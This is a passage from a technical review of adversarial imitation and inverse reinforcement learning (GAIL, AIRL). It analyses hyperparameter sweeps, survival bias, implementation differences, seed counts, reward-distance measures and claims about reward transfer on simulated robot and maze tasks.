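The researchers first ran a wide sweep of 57 settings, with about 12,000 random combinations per task. They then removed clearly inferior options and ran a main sweep of 43 settings, with about 25,000 combinations per task. They ran each combination once on each task.

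Orsini and colleagues scored each run by its average return at ten points during training, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. To judge an option, such as a particular regularizer, they took the 95th percentile of the scores of all runs that used it. This is roughly the score someone would reach by trying 13 random combinations with that option and keeping the best, because the chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about one half.

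The 95th percentile across runs of performance averaged over training shows what a method can achieve better than how reliably it does so. An option that fails in 94% of runs can still have an excellent 95th percentile. Averaging over training also hides collapse. A run that reaches expert level at once and collapses halfway through scores about 0.5, the same as a run that learns nothing until halfway through and then performs perfectly.

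The spread across all combinations is a better guide to reliability. The table gives percentiles of the final scores on the walking robots.

| Robot | Wide sweep, 90th | Wide sweep, 99th | Main sweep, 90th | Main sweep, 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Walker2d | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
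| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 1.01 |

In the wide sweep, nine out of ten combinations scored below a fifth of the expert's score on Ant and close to random on Humanoid. In the main sweep, the 90th-percentile score on Ant rose from 0.18 to 0.90, although the researchers had not narrowed the ranges for the discriminator's size, learning rate or regularizer. They had dropped small critics, two extreme discount factors, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns almost entirely from fresh data and so needs many more environment steps. Those three changes alone removed seven-eighths of the wide sweep's combinations.

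Orsini and colleagues also dropped FAIRL's mapping, the limits on reward size, and AIRL's log-probability term, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to reinforcement learning. But much of the apparent fragility of adversarial training probably comes from the policy optimizer, which would be sensitive to its settings even with a fixed reward. They have released their raw results, which anyone could use to compute how often each option fails.

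### Weak discriminators did best

Spectral normalization was the best discriminator regularizer overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay performed about equally well, only slightly behind it. This surprised the researchers, who had not seen anyone use dropout or weight decay in adversarial imitation. On the four easiest robots (all but Humanoid), well-tuned agents performed excellently over 30 seeds without a regularizer. Regularization mattered more on Humanoid and on the hand tasks.

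The result on the easy robots conflicts with that of Blondé and colleagues, whose off-policy agents received almost no reward without a gradient penalty. They used a single combination of settings, and the discriminator's learning rate is a likely reason for the difference. Without a regularizer, the discriminator's best learning rate in the main sweep was 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's best rate of 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The same was true with an entropy bonus or the positive-unlabelled loss, neither of which changes the inside of the network. The discriminator's rate mattered much less with the other regularizers.

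Adam changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so at 10⁻⁶ a discriminator weight needs about 100,000 updates to change by 0.1. Other best-performing values also weaken the discriminator. A single hidden layer worked best, the best dropout rates removed half of the inputs and three-quarters of the hidden units, and the best weight decay was far stronger than supervised learning normally uses. However, doubling the number of discriminator updates helped slightly on the hand tasks.

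In the one-state model of GAIL, by contrast, training oscillates unless the discriminator learns much faster than the policy. Learning rates under Adam aren't directly comparable with the rates in that model, but this alone is unlikely to explain a discriminator learning rate two orders of magnitude below the policy's. The model leaves out the possibility that the discriminator perfectly separates expert data from policy data, which is probably a greater danger than oscillation with 550 pairs in a large space.

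However, a slow discriminator may be poorly optimized. With so few pairs, the exact solution of the unregularized classification loss probably separates the two data sets completely, which makes it useless as a reward. A discriminator with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ may do well because it never reaches that solution. Its optimization error, as defined here, could then be large, and reducing it would make the policy worse.

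Settings also interacted. On Ant, for example, the effect of a regularizer depended on observation normalization, which rescales each sensor reading to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Normalization often changed scores more than the choice of reward mapping or policy optimizer, and it helped in some environments and hurt in others. One plausible reason is that it changes the distances between states. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.01, normalizing multiplies differences in that angle by 100, so a discriminator with the same limit on its slope can separate states that are much closer together in the original units. Papers that vary one setting and keep the rest fixed can therefore reach conclusions that apply only to those fixed values.

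Starting with a good policy, pretrained by behavioural cloning, helped little. The policy usually got worse quickly because the critic and discriminator that then updated it were still random.

### The cost of AIRL's log-probability term

In the wide sweep, the log π(a|s) term in AIRL's discriminator significantly hurt performance, mainly when the policy optimizer was soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a buffer of old experience. AIRL's shaping function had little effect on scores.

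The buffer suggests an explanation, the same mismatch that AIRL's own 20-iteration buffer can cause. Let μ(a|s) be the average policy that produced the data in the buffer, and d_μ(s) the share of those data in state s. The ideal function is then

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(π(a|s) / μ(a|s)) + log(d_E(s) / d_μ(s))

The second term changes whenever the policy does, so the network must keep relearning it. The term also distorts the reward. Suppose that in the one-state example the learner has reached the expert's probability of 0.7 for action 1, but the buffer still averages 0.5. The ideal f then gives action 1 a reward 1.695 higher than action 2's, twice the correct difference of 0.847.

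The best combination that Orsini and colleagues found uses SAC and AIRL's reward mapping, without the log-probability term or the shaping function. It imitates the expert very well, but like GAIL it leaves no usable reward once the policy matches the expert. Tuning for return therefore removed the two parts of AIRL that, as Orsini and colleagues note, Fu and colleagues introduced to recover rewards, not to speed up learning.

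### Survival bias

On five of the ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops the pen. On these tasks, an agent can score well without imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues explained this with an example that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A second agent moves from state 1 to state 2, then returns to state 1 and goes through state 2 again before reaching the goal.

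GAIL's ideal discriminator against this looping agent gives 1/2 for the move from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back. The rewards −log(1 − D) are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the first two as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms.) With γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns

0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

and the looping path earns

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

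The discriminator identifies the wasted move perfectly and gives it the lowest possible reward. The agent still gains from the move because it then collects the reward for leaving state 1 a second time. This incentive to prolong episodes is called survival bias.

The bias helps on tasks where the goal is to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 1/2 everywhere, without training it or using demonstrations, and their agent reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's return and better than behavioural cloning. The same bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. On two tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push a block, an agent with GAIL's mapping failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

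The reward log D is always negative, so it encourages an agent to end the episode as soon as it can. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent also learns to finish early.

As a remedy, Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and mark it with an extra input. Demonstrations and learner episodes both include this state, so the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state.

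In the example, suppose the learner already matches the expert, so that D is 1/2 on everything they both do, including waiting in the absorbing state. Every step then earns 0.69 forever, and the expert's path earns a total of 69.3. One loop replaces a step that earns 0.69 with one that earns nothing, which lowers the total to 68.6, so the learner no longer gains by looping. In practice, the researchers trained the critic on the absorbing transitions step by step. Computing the total future reward with a single formula was much less stable, perhaps because at γ = 0.99 that formula multiplies any error in the absorbing state's reward by 99.

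Survival bias is a flaw in the objective. The proof that the expert's policy solves GAIL's game compares occupancy measures of equal total size, but without absorbing states the total depends on episode length. A perfect optimizer would find the looping policy more reliably than a poor one. Of the four errors, this is the closest to misspecification, because the method in effect assumes that the expert places no value on what happens after an episode ends.

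AIRL assigns terminal states a value of zero, and the resulting failure can look exactly like an optimization failure. Kostrikov and colleagues blame this zero value for "training instability" on tasks with a survival bonus. An AIRL agent that learns to fall over early in training produces the same score curve as one whose discriminator has become too accurate.

In the sweep, GAIL's mapping performed far better than the others on the five variable-length tasks when there was no absorbing state. With the absorbing state, it lost this advantage, and AIRL's mapping performed best on every task that had demonstrations from a trained agent. Comparisons of mappings on Hopper, Walker2d or Ant without the absorbing state may therefore mostly measure which mapping favours survival.

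### Human demonstrations

The ranking changed again with human demonstrations. GAIL's mapping beat AIRL's on the door and hammer tasks. The positive-unlabelled loss, which was not among the best regularizers elsewhere, beat spectral normalization. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularization also worked better with human data, and on the door task it was better to leave the expert's actions out of the discriminator's input.

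Part of the reason is that the agent can't reproduce what the human demonstrators did. The agent's episodes always last 200 steps, but the demonstrators chose when to stop, and some of their demonstrations are longer. People also pause to think, so in some states the most common action is to do nothing and the useful action is rare. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's mapping works better here because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, unlike the reverse KL divergence behind AIRL's mapping. They caution that two tasks are too few for a general conclusion.

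High scores on these tasks don't always mean better imitation. On the hammer task with human data, a perfect copy of the demonstrators would score 1, but the best run in the main sweep ended at 5.55, and 1% of combinations ended above 3. Some of the demonstrations had low returns and were probably failures, so an agent that ignores them will score higher than one that imitates faithfully. Return is a sensible measure of task performance but a poor test of whether training found the solution to an imitation problem.

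### One algorithm, several implementations

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests several public implementations of GAIL and AIRL on a set of very small tasks, each meant to expose a single weakness. The tests used 15 seeds and mostly default settings, with no tuning. Two of the tasks test for survival bias directly. In both, the agent can keep moving between two states for ten steps or end the episode early. Every step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other.

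The GAIL implementations in the libraries *imitation* and *Stable Baselines* matched the expert on a task with a reward of +1 per step, and did worse than a random policy on a task with a reward of −1 per step. The GAIL code published with AIRL did the reverse. A researcher's conclusion about whether GAIL works on either task would therefore have depended on the implementation they used.

Differences also appeared on fixed-length tasks. On one where the agent has to follow a random parabola, the *imitation* version of AIRL came close to the expert, while the original implementation did worse than random. On a task where the agent walks to a nearby goal on a large grid, the original implementation did better than the *imitation* version when both used the same kind of reward.

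These tasks help separate sources of error because data were plentiful. Each algorithm received 500,000 expert steps, as many as it took itself. In the task *LargestSum*, the agent sees 50 random numbers and makes one decision, which is to choose the half with the larger sum. Behavioural cloning matched the expert, but most other algorithms, including GAIL and AIRL, did not. Neither a shortage of data nor compounding mistakes over a long episode can explain this, so the most likely cause is failed optimization, which better hyperparameter settings might well fix.

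AIRL with a state-only reward did poorly on the same task because of approximation error, since the true reward depends on the action. In another task, the learner starts in a part of the environment that the expert never visits. The demonstrations contain no information about which outcome is better from there, and every method that relied on them failed.

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) published benchmark scores for their library, *imitation*. They used five simulated robots, prevented early termination so that survival bias could not affect the results, and ran five seeds. The table gives mean returns with 95% confidence intervals.

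| Policy | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 ± 22 | −272 ± 36 | −60 ± 59 | 1 ± 7 | −22 ± 63 |
| Expert | 2,408 ± 110 | 3,465 ± 162 | 2,631 ± 19 | 298 ± 1 | 2,673 ± 112 |
| GAIL | 2,126 ± 119 | 3,010 ± 157 | 2,671 ± 27 | 294 ± 2 | 2,643 ± 98 |
| AIRL | −110 ± 37 | 3,444 ± 189 | 2,675 ± 24 | 276 ± 6 | 722 ± 81 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,953 ± 123 | 3,446 ± 130 | 2,243 ± 20 | 283 ± 1 | 2,512 ± 86 |

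GAIL came close to the expert on every robot. AIRL came close on three, but it covered only 9% of the distance between a random policy and the expert on Ant, and 28% on Walker. Fu and colleagues had reported good results on Ant. Gleave and colleagues point out that the original paper used a custom version of Ant and did not test Walker, so AIRL's low scores do not clearly show a failure to reproduce a published result.

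The Ant result is still informative about AIRL. In this library, GAIL and AIRL share most of their training code and differ only in the discriminator. GAIL and behavioural cloning both learned to control Ant well, so the task can be learned from demonstrations. AIRL's interval of ±37 over five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 30, which is far smaller than its shortfall of about 2,500. The runs all failed in the same way, and a researcher who used agreement between seeds as a test of convergence would have judged that they had converged.

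More recent evidence comes mostly from papers that used GAIL and AIRL as baselines. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* used the same settings for every mapping and reported baseline trends in line with those of Orsini and colleagues. AIRL's mapping did slightly better than GAIL's on robots, but both it and log D did poorly on the simplified Atari games. These are the two standard mappings that can give unboundedly negative rewards to behaviour unlike the expert's. Because the games vary in length, a bias towards ending the episode could explain both poor results.

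*ARM-IRL* (2025) applied GAIL and AIRL to restoring power after a failure by switching lines in an electricity network and rerouting traffic in its communication network. GAIL was adequate on each problem alone but did much worse when they were combined, whereas AIRL finished faster than the expert. The paper attributes GAIL's failure to the complexity of the task. But the score is the number of steps needed to restore all critical loads, and an always-positive reward that stops at the end of an episode would encourage slow restoration. Adding an absorbing state would be a simple way to test which explanation is right.

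### Seeds and error bars

The number of seeds behind published results varies widely. Ghasemipour et al. used three, Blondé et al. and Luo et al. used five, Kostrikov et al. used ten, Freire et al. used 15, and Orsini et al. used 30 for their final learning curves. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.5σ to either side with three seeds, 1.2σ with five, 0.7σ with ten and 0.4σ with 30.

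Five seeds are enough to detect a complete failure, such as AIRL's on Ant, but not a moderate improvement in a method whose returns vary widely between seeds. For example, the baseline in the C-GAIL experiments had a mean return of 3,268 on Ant, with a standard deviation of 1,301. With five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for that mean runs from about 1,650 to 4,880, which includes the penalized version's mean of 4,239. The results support the thirtyfold drop in standard deviation much better than the rise in the mean.

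Readers also have to check what the error bars represent. Kostrikov and colleagues shade half a standard deviation, while Gleave and colleagues print 95% confidence intervals. With five seeds, the confidence interval is two and a half times as wide as the half-standard-deviation band for the same runs.

### Choosing settings without the true reward

Nearly all these scores depend on the true reward, which a real user of imitation learning doesn't have. A user who had it could train on it directly and wouldn't need demonstrations. Researchers have it because they work with simulated tasks, and many of them tune on it. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) gives its baselines the same tuning effort as its own method and samples 1,000 random hyperparameter combinations per environment, but picks the best values by the true success rate. *A Comparison of Imitation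 Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) scores each combination by the best of ten evaluations during training.

Picking the best run inflates results even when the settings make no difference. If 25 runs differ only by luck, the best is on average about two standard deviations above the mean.

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, studied how to choose hyperparameters without the true reward. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks, using behavioural cloning, an adversarial method and a non-adversarial method that also matches the expert's distribution. For each method and task, they sampled 100 hyperparameter combinations and ran each with five seeds. They then simulated 100 users, each of whom saw 25 of those combinations and picked one using a measure that doesn't require the true reward.

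The best measure for choosing an algorithm and its settings was the Wasserstein distance between the states that the agent visits and those in the demonstrations. Choosing both with this measure gave an average return close to the demonstrator's. Comparing the agent's actions with the expert's on the demonstrated states worked less well, because it doesn't account for the states that the agent's own mistakes lead to. Using held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference.

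On the hand tasks, however, all three algorithms did far better when hyperparameters were chosen using the true return. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that this usual practice can seriously overestimate how well a method would work for someone with only demonstrations. They also attribute scores well above the expert's to this selection, since all of these methods are designed to copy the expert.

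For the adversarial method, choosing the run with the highest return under its own learned reward usually gave worse policies than choosing by comparing actions. Each run has its own discriminator, which changes throughout training, and the scale of the learned reward depends on the settings. A run can have a high learned return because of a good policy or a weak discriminator. Similarly, AIRL users can't identify the most accurate of several recovered rewards by how much reward each policy collects.

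The Wasserstein distance doesn't solve this problem for rewards either, because an agent can visit exactly the right states while its discriminator is constant. A more relevant check would be to train a new policy from scratch on each recovered reward and measure that policy's distance from the demonstrations. This doesn't require the true reward, and it would detect a reward that has lost its earlier signal, but not unwanted shaping, which leaves behaviour in the original environment unchanged.

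### From scores to reward error

Return is still the standard measure for evaluating methods, though not always for selecting hyperparameters. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) scores every method by average episodic reward, and treats outperforming the teacher as a better result than staying close to it. Researchers can use such scores to show that a method depends heavily on its settings. Attributing that dependence to optimization error takes more care, because some settings change the solution that exact optimization would reach.

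The discount factor was among the most important settings in the sweep by Orsini and colleagues, but it is part of the objective, as are the regularizer and the information that the discriminator receives. Sensitivity to any of these is not evidence that an optimizer failed. Sensitivity to learning rates, batch sizes or initial weights can be, because the exact solution doesn't depend on them.

For those settings, a sweep could put a lower limit on optimization error without anyone computing an exact solution. Suppose that two runs use the same demonstrations, objective and reward class, and return the rewards r̂_a and r̂_b. If the exact solution r₁ is unique, then

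d(r̂_a, r̂_b) ≤ d(r̂_a, r₁) + d(r₁, r̂_b)

so at least one of the runs has an optimization error of half the distance between them or more. In the one-state example, rewards of 1.2 and 0.9 would show that one of the runs is at least 0.15 away from the exact solution, even to someone who didn't know that the solution is 0.847. The true error of the first run is 0.353, so the limit can be well below the actual error, and two runs that agree give no limit at all.

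Such a sweep would have to save the recovered rewards, keep AIRL's log-probability term, and train the discriminator on data from the current policy. The distance d would also have to be unaffected by reward shaping, since otherwise the exact solution would not be unique.

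## Tests of recovered rewards against a known true reward

Comparing two runs gives only a lower limit on their optimization error. When the expert is simulated, researchers know the true reward and can measure the total error of a recovered one. They either train a new policy on the recovered reward or compute its distance from the true reward.

### AIRL's original tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. Every action in state 0 earned a reward of 1, and each episode started in state 1. They stored the learned reward as a table and computed policies by soft value iteration, which applies the equations for Q and V repeatedly until the values stop changing. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the expert's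 advantage function, which is a shaped version of the true reward.

Under a newly drawn transition matrix, a policy optimized for the recovered state-only reward performed optimally, while one optimized for the recovered state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. Soft value iteration finds the policy almost exactly, so a weak policy optimizer can't explain this difference. The cause is non-identifiability, which the state-only form removes.

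The match with the true reward is better than AIRL's theorem promises. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, whereas randomly drawn transition matrices normally produce random outcomes. If the discriminator sees sampled next states, the true reward isn't even the exact solution. Suppose that the learner already matches the expert, and let c be the share of the variation in the next state's value that the choice of action explains. Among multiples of the expert's value function V, the best shaping function is then approximately cV. If c is the same in every state, the recovered reward is, up to a constant, approximately

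g(s) = c · r(s) − (1 − c) · H(s)

where H(s) is the entropy of the expert's policy in state s. (This calculation and the other worked examples in this section are the author's own.) With deterministic dynamics, c is 1 and the formula gives the true reward. A tabular program can avoid the problem in random environments by averaging over next states with the known transition matrix.

Fu and colleagues next tested transfer in two physics simulations. In one, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze, where a wall forced it around the left side during training and a different wall forced it around the right side in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the test version had its two front legs shortened and disabled. They also tested GAN-GCL, the trajectory-level method that Finn and colleagues proposed. The table gives mean true returns over five runs.

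| Method | Reward depends on | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | Known | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Switching from the state-action reward to the state-only reward closed 98% of the gap to the true reward in the maze and 48% on the ant. Under the new policy, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original ant had run sideways, so the reward captured more than the expert's movements.

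The ant's remaining shortfall has many possible causes. Unlike the 16-state test, this experiment used function approximators instead of tables, learned from sampled experience, trained the policy with TRPO, and required a second TRPO run on the recovered reward. The small reward class may also have contributed. According to Fu and colleagues, the reward term g was a linear function, while the shaping term h was a two-layer neural network. A linear function can represent forward speed if velocity is one of its inputs, but it can't represent distance to a goal in the middle of a maze.

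The averages may also hide variation between runs. A mean of 130.3 could come from five mediocre rewards, or from two that matched the true reward and three that scored about 7. In the second case, the procedure would work well in some runs, and its main problem would be unreliability.

The state-only restriction also made imitation worse in some of the original environments. With 50 demonstrations, state-action AIRL scored 1,840 on Half-Cheetah and state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,811 for the expert. On Ant, they scored 1,239 and 1,089, compared with 1,538 for the expert. Approximation error or less successful training could explain the state-only version's lower scores. Choosing by imitation score in these two environments would have favored the state-action version, whose rewards did not transfer.

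### What retraining can and can't reveal

Both of these transfer experiments are re-optimization tests, which train a new policy from scratch on a recovered reward and score that policy by the true reward. The score depends on both the recovered reward and the new policy's training, so a good reward can score poorly if that training goes badly.

If an agent must make ten correct binary choices in a row to earn a true reward of 1, choosing at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. The agent then has a 9% chance of seeing the reward in 100 attempts, so even a perfectly recovered reward would usually fail a test of that length. The expert's advantage function would pass easily because it scores the correct option higher at every step, but it is less reliable than the true reward if the environment changes.

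A recovered reward can also fail because of its scale. In the one-state example, the exact reward of 0.847 leads a learner with an entropy weight of 1 to take action 1 with probability 0.70. Dividing that reward by ten doesn't change which action is better, but it lowers the probability to 0.52.

A poor reward can pass just as easily. A new policy trained without an entropy bonus will always choose action 1 if the recovered reward for it is positive, whether the value is 0.01 or 100. Testing in a changed environment is more demanding, but it still covers only the choices that matter in that environment. In the shifted maze, a reward that increased steadily toward the goal might pass, even though it would send an agent past the goal if nothing stopped it there.

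When a policy trained on the recovered reward fails, training another on the true reward, with the same algorithm and budget, helps to interpret the failure. If the second policy also fails, the test provides little information about the recovered reward. If it succeeds, the recovered reward is either wrong or harder to optimize. Fu and colleagues included this control and showed that TRPO could learn to move the disabled ant using the true reward.

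### Measuring the distance between rewards

A reward distance avoids the second training run. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It has three steps:

1. Remove shaping from each reward by computing C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γ r(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γ r(S, A, S')]. Here S and S' are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions.
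2. Choose a set of transitions, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over that set.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The first step cancels any potential difference added to r. The correlation in the second step is unaffected by added constants and positive changes of scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

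The choice of transitions matters. In Fu and colleagues' three-state example, shaping moved the rewards of +1 and −1 from the return trips to the outbound actions. With γ = 1 and uniform distributions over states and actions, the distances between the true and shaped rewards are:

| Transitions compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Those possible in the original environment | 1 | 0 |
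| Every combination of state, action and next state | 0 | 0.71 |
| Those possible after swapping A and B | −1 | 1 |

The same recovered reward is therefore perfect, unrelated to the true reward, or completely wrong, depending on where the two are compared. Sampling transitions only from the original environment would miss the problem found in the transfer test.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between rewards that includes the one Skalse and Abate used in their theorems on misspecification. It uses the environment's dynamics directly. One version replaces each reward with the advantage function of a fixed policy, rescales it to a standard size, and measures the remaining difference. With a random policy, this distance in the three-state example is 0 in the original environment and the maximum possible after the swap. Predicting transfer with STARC therefore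 requires knowing the new environment's dynamics.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues applied EPIC to rewards that AIRL had learned in a point-mass maze. Both the state-only and the state-action rewards were several times further from the true reward than rewards learned from labelled examples or from comparisons between trajectories. Policies trained on the AIRL rewards did well in the original maze but poorly in a changed one.

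That result conflicts with the state-only score of −8.82 in Fu and colleagues' maze. In Peng and colleagues' experiment in a similar maze, unregularized AIRL also fell well short of the expert. The theoretical conditions for recovering the reward are nearly the same in all three experiments, so they can't explain why the results differ. Differences in implementation, settings or luck during training are more likely explanations.

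Distance from the true reward is also a limited measure of failed training because it combines all four errors into one number. None of these maze experiments computed the exact solution needed to separate them.

### Changing the policy optimizer

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the most explicit attempt to attribute poor transfer to optimization. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou ran AIRL with either PPO, which learns from fresh data, or SAC, which reuses old data. They then trained new policies on each recovered reward with PPO or SAC, and tested all four combinations on five transfers with five seeds each. Three transfers were between mazes with different walls, and the other two applied a reward learned on the normal ant to the disabled ant or to one with legs twice as long.

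Using PPO for AIRL and SAC for retraining performed nearly as well as training SAC on the true reward in all five cases. Rewards recovered with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm did the retraining. Using PPO for both steps beat the remaining methods only in the maze where the wall moves from one side to the other.

This design separates the effect of the algorithm used to learn the reward from the effect of the algorithm used to retrain on it, which Fu and colleagues had combined. When SAC did all the retraining, the rewards that AIRL had learned with PPO were better than those it had learned with SAC. When SAC and PPO each trained a new policy on the same PPO-based reward, SAC did better. Many of the PPO-based rewards were evidently good enough for SAC but failed the test when PPO did the retraining.

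However, the only control trained on the true reward used SAC, so PPO might have done badly in the harder mazes even with the true reward. The experiment also measured only how well new policies performed, not how close the recovered rewards were to the true one.

The printed procedure is ambiguous about which reward the new policy receives. It specifies log D − log(1 − D), which is zero everywhere at AIRL's solution if D still contains the old policy's probabilities. If D contains the new policy's probabilities instead, the formula equals f plus an entropy bonus. That reward can transfer, because f differs from g only by the potential difference γh(s') − h(s), which doesn't change the optimal policy in any environment.

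### Do random matrices resemble physical dynamics?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that the environment rarely prevents transfer. They require P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where P holds the transition probabilities under the expert's policy. Nobody observes P in a complex environment, so they treat it as random. For each row, they draw independent values from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum, which makes every possible set of probabilities for the row equally likely.

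They prove that one singular value of P − I is then exactly 0, because every row of P sums to 1. The others lie within a distance of order |S|^(−1/4) of 1, because each row of a large random P spreads its probability thinly over all the states, which makes P close to a matrix with 1/|S| in every position. That matrix has rank one, so P − I behaves like −I in all directions but one. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states showed the same pattern.

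Real robots and maze agents move only to nearby states. In a random transition matrix with 2,500 states, by contrast, the most likely next state typically has a probability of only about 0.3%, and the next-state distributions of any two states, however far apart, overlap by about half. A robot with these dynamics could be lying on the ground at one moment and be almost anywhere, in almost any posture, at the next.

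The singular values are very different when an agent can move only to nearby states. For example, if 2,500 states form a ring and the agent moves one step left or right with equal probability, P − I still has rank 2,499, but its smallest nonzero singular value is about 0.000003 instead of nearly 1. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou extend their proof to known obstacles, but only if the obstacles affect relatively few states. In their maze simulations, wider barriers moved the singular values further from 1.

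A more basic problem is that the rank requirement doesn't guarantee that AIRL recovers the reward. Write the error in the recovered reward as b(s). If the recovered reward explains the same behaviour, then for some function Φ of the state,

b(s) = γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

for every action a. The right side must therefore be the same for every action, and this is what restricts Φ. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou average the equation over actions, which discards the restriction. After averaging, any Φ at all satisfies the equation for some b.

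The proof then shows that Φ is constant when b is zero and γ approaches 1. But b is the unknown error, so assuming it is zero assumes the conclusion. The ring also shows that a small singular value isn't dangerous in itself, because the one there belongs to a smooth potential that would change the reward by at most 0.000003 with γ = 1.

Gleave and Toyer's checkerboard is a counterexample because AIRL may return the wrong reward there even when P − I has the required rank. P − I has that rank if the expert takes each available move with nonzero probability, since the expert can then eventually reach any square from any other.

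With at least two actions, the conclusion is still correct for almost all random matrices. In an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, requiring the right side to be equal for all actions gives 48 equations but only 15 unknowns, which are the differences between the values of Φ. Random equations therefore almost always force Φ to be constant. This explains why a state-only reward could succeed in the random environments that Fu and colleagues used, but doesn't show that the same is true of maze or ant environments.

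*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the rank requirement to challenge Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition. In its example, states 1 and 3 lead only to themselves, while state 2 leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3. State 2's transitions link all the states, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. The paper concludes that AIRL can't recover the reward in this environment.

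Whether this is true depends on where the probabilities of 1/3 come from. If state 2 has only one action, with a random outcome, the expert makes no choices and every reward is consistent with its behaviour. But AIRL's theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, so the expert must be choosing among three actions. If states 1 and 3 offer one action each, an expert who chooses all three destinations equally often must value them equally. The reward in state 2 is then log 3 (about 1.10) lower than in the other two states, so the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The example therefore doesn't refute decomposability in the setting of the theorem.

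### Variance, entropy or old data?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou reason that if the environment isn't at fault, the policy optimizer must be. They consider an update that weights each sample by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π is the current policy and π_b is the policy that collected the data. The weight is always 1 when the current policy collected the data, but it varies when an older policy did. For example, if the older policy takes two actions equally often and the current one takes the first with probability 0.7, the weight has a variance of 0.16. They argue that this extra variance destabilizes off-policy training and prevents AIRL from recovering the reward accurately.

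SAC doesn't normally use such weights, however, because its critic is trained on stored transitions with the next action sampled from the current policy. The critic update in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) doesn't use them either. The variance of these weights therefore can't explain why SAC recovered worse rewards.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has two authors in common with the variance paper, describes the same five transfers but blames SAC's entropy bonus instead. It claims that AIRL with SAC recovers

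r'(s) = r(s) + γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γα E[log π(a'|s')]

where α is the entropy weight. The last term depends on the expert's policy in the original environment, so it would make the reward less useful elsewhere.

The derivation assumes that the expert maximizes reward alone while the learner also maximizes entropy. In the terminology used here, this would be a misspecification error. But if each state has a single best action, such an expert takes it with probability 1, so log π is zero and the extra term disappears. If the expert instead follows the maximum-entropy model with the same entropy weight, the expert's and learner's entropy terms cancel. The theorem therefore explains poor transfer only in special cases, such as an expert who randomizes between equally good actions.

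Counting entropy twice can distort the recovered reward. AIRL's usual reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus, and SAC adds another. In the one-state example, an extra bonus with a weight of 1 would make the learner take action 1 with probability 0.60 instead of 0.70. AIRL's f would still be correct there, because the learner has only one state to visit. In a larger environment, a learner that is too random would visit different states from the expert, which would distort the reward.

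Old data can also distort the recovered reward. As the previous section showed, training the discriminator on a buffer of data from earlier policies biases f, and averaging over more seeds would not remove that bias.

Switching from PPO to SAC changes the entropy bonus, the use of old data and the efficiency of policy learning together, so the transfer results can't show which one matters. One test would be to run SAC with the discriminator trained only on fresh data, and another would be to run it without the extra entropy bonus. If either change alone produced rewards that transferred as well as PPO's, the factor it altered would be the main cause.

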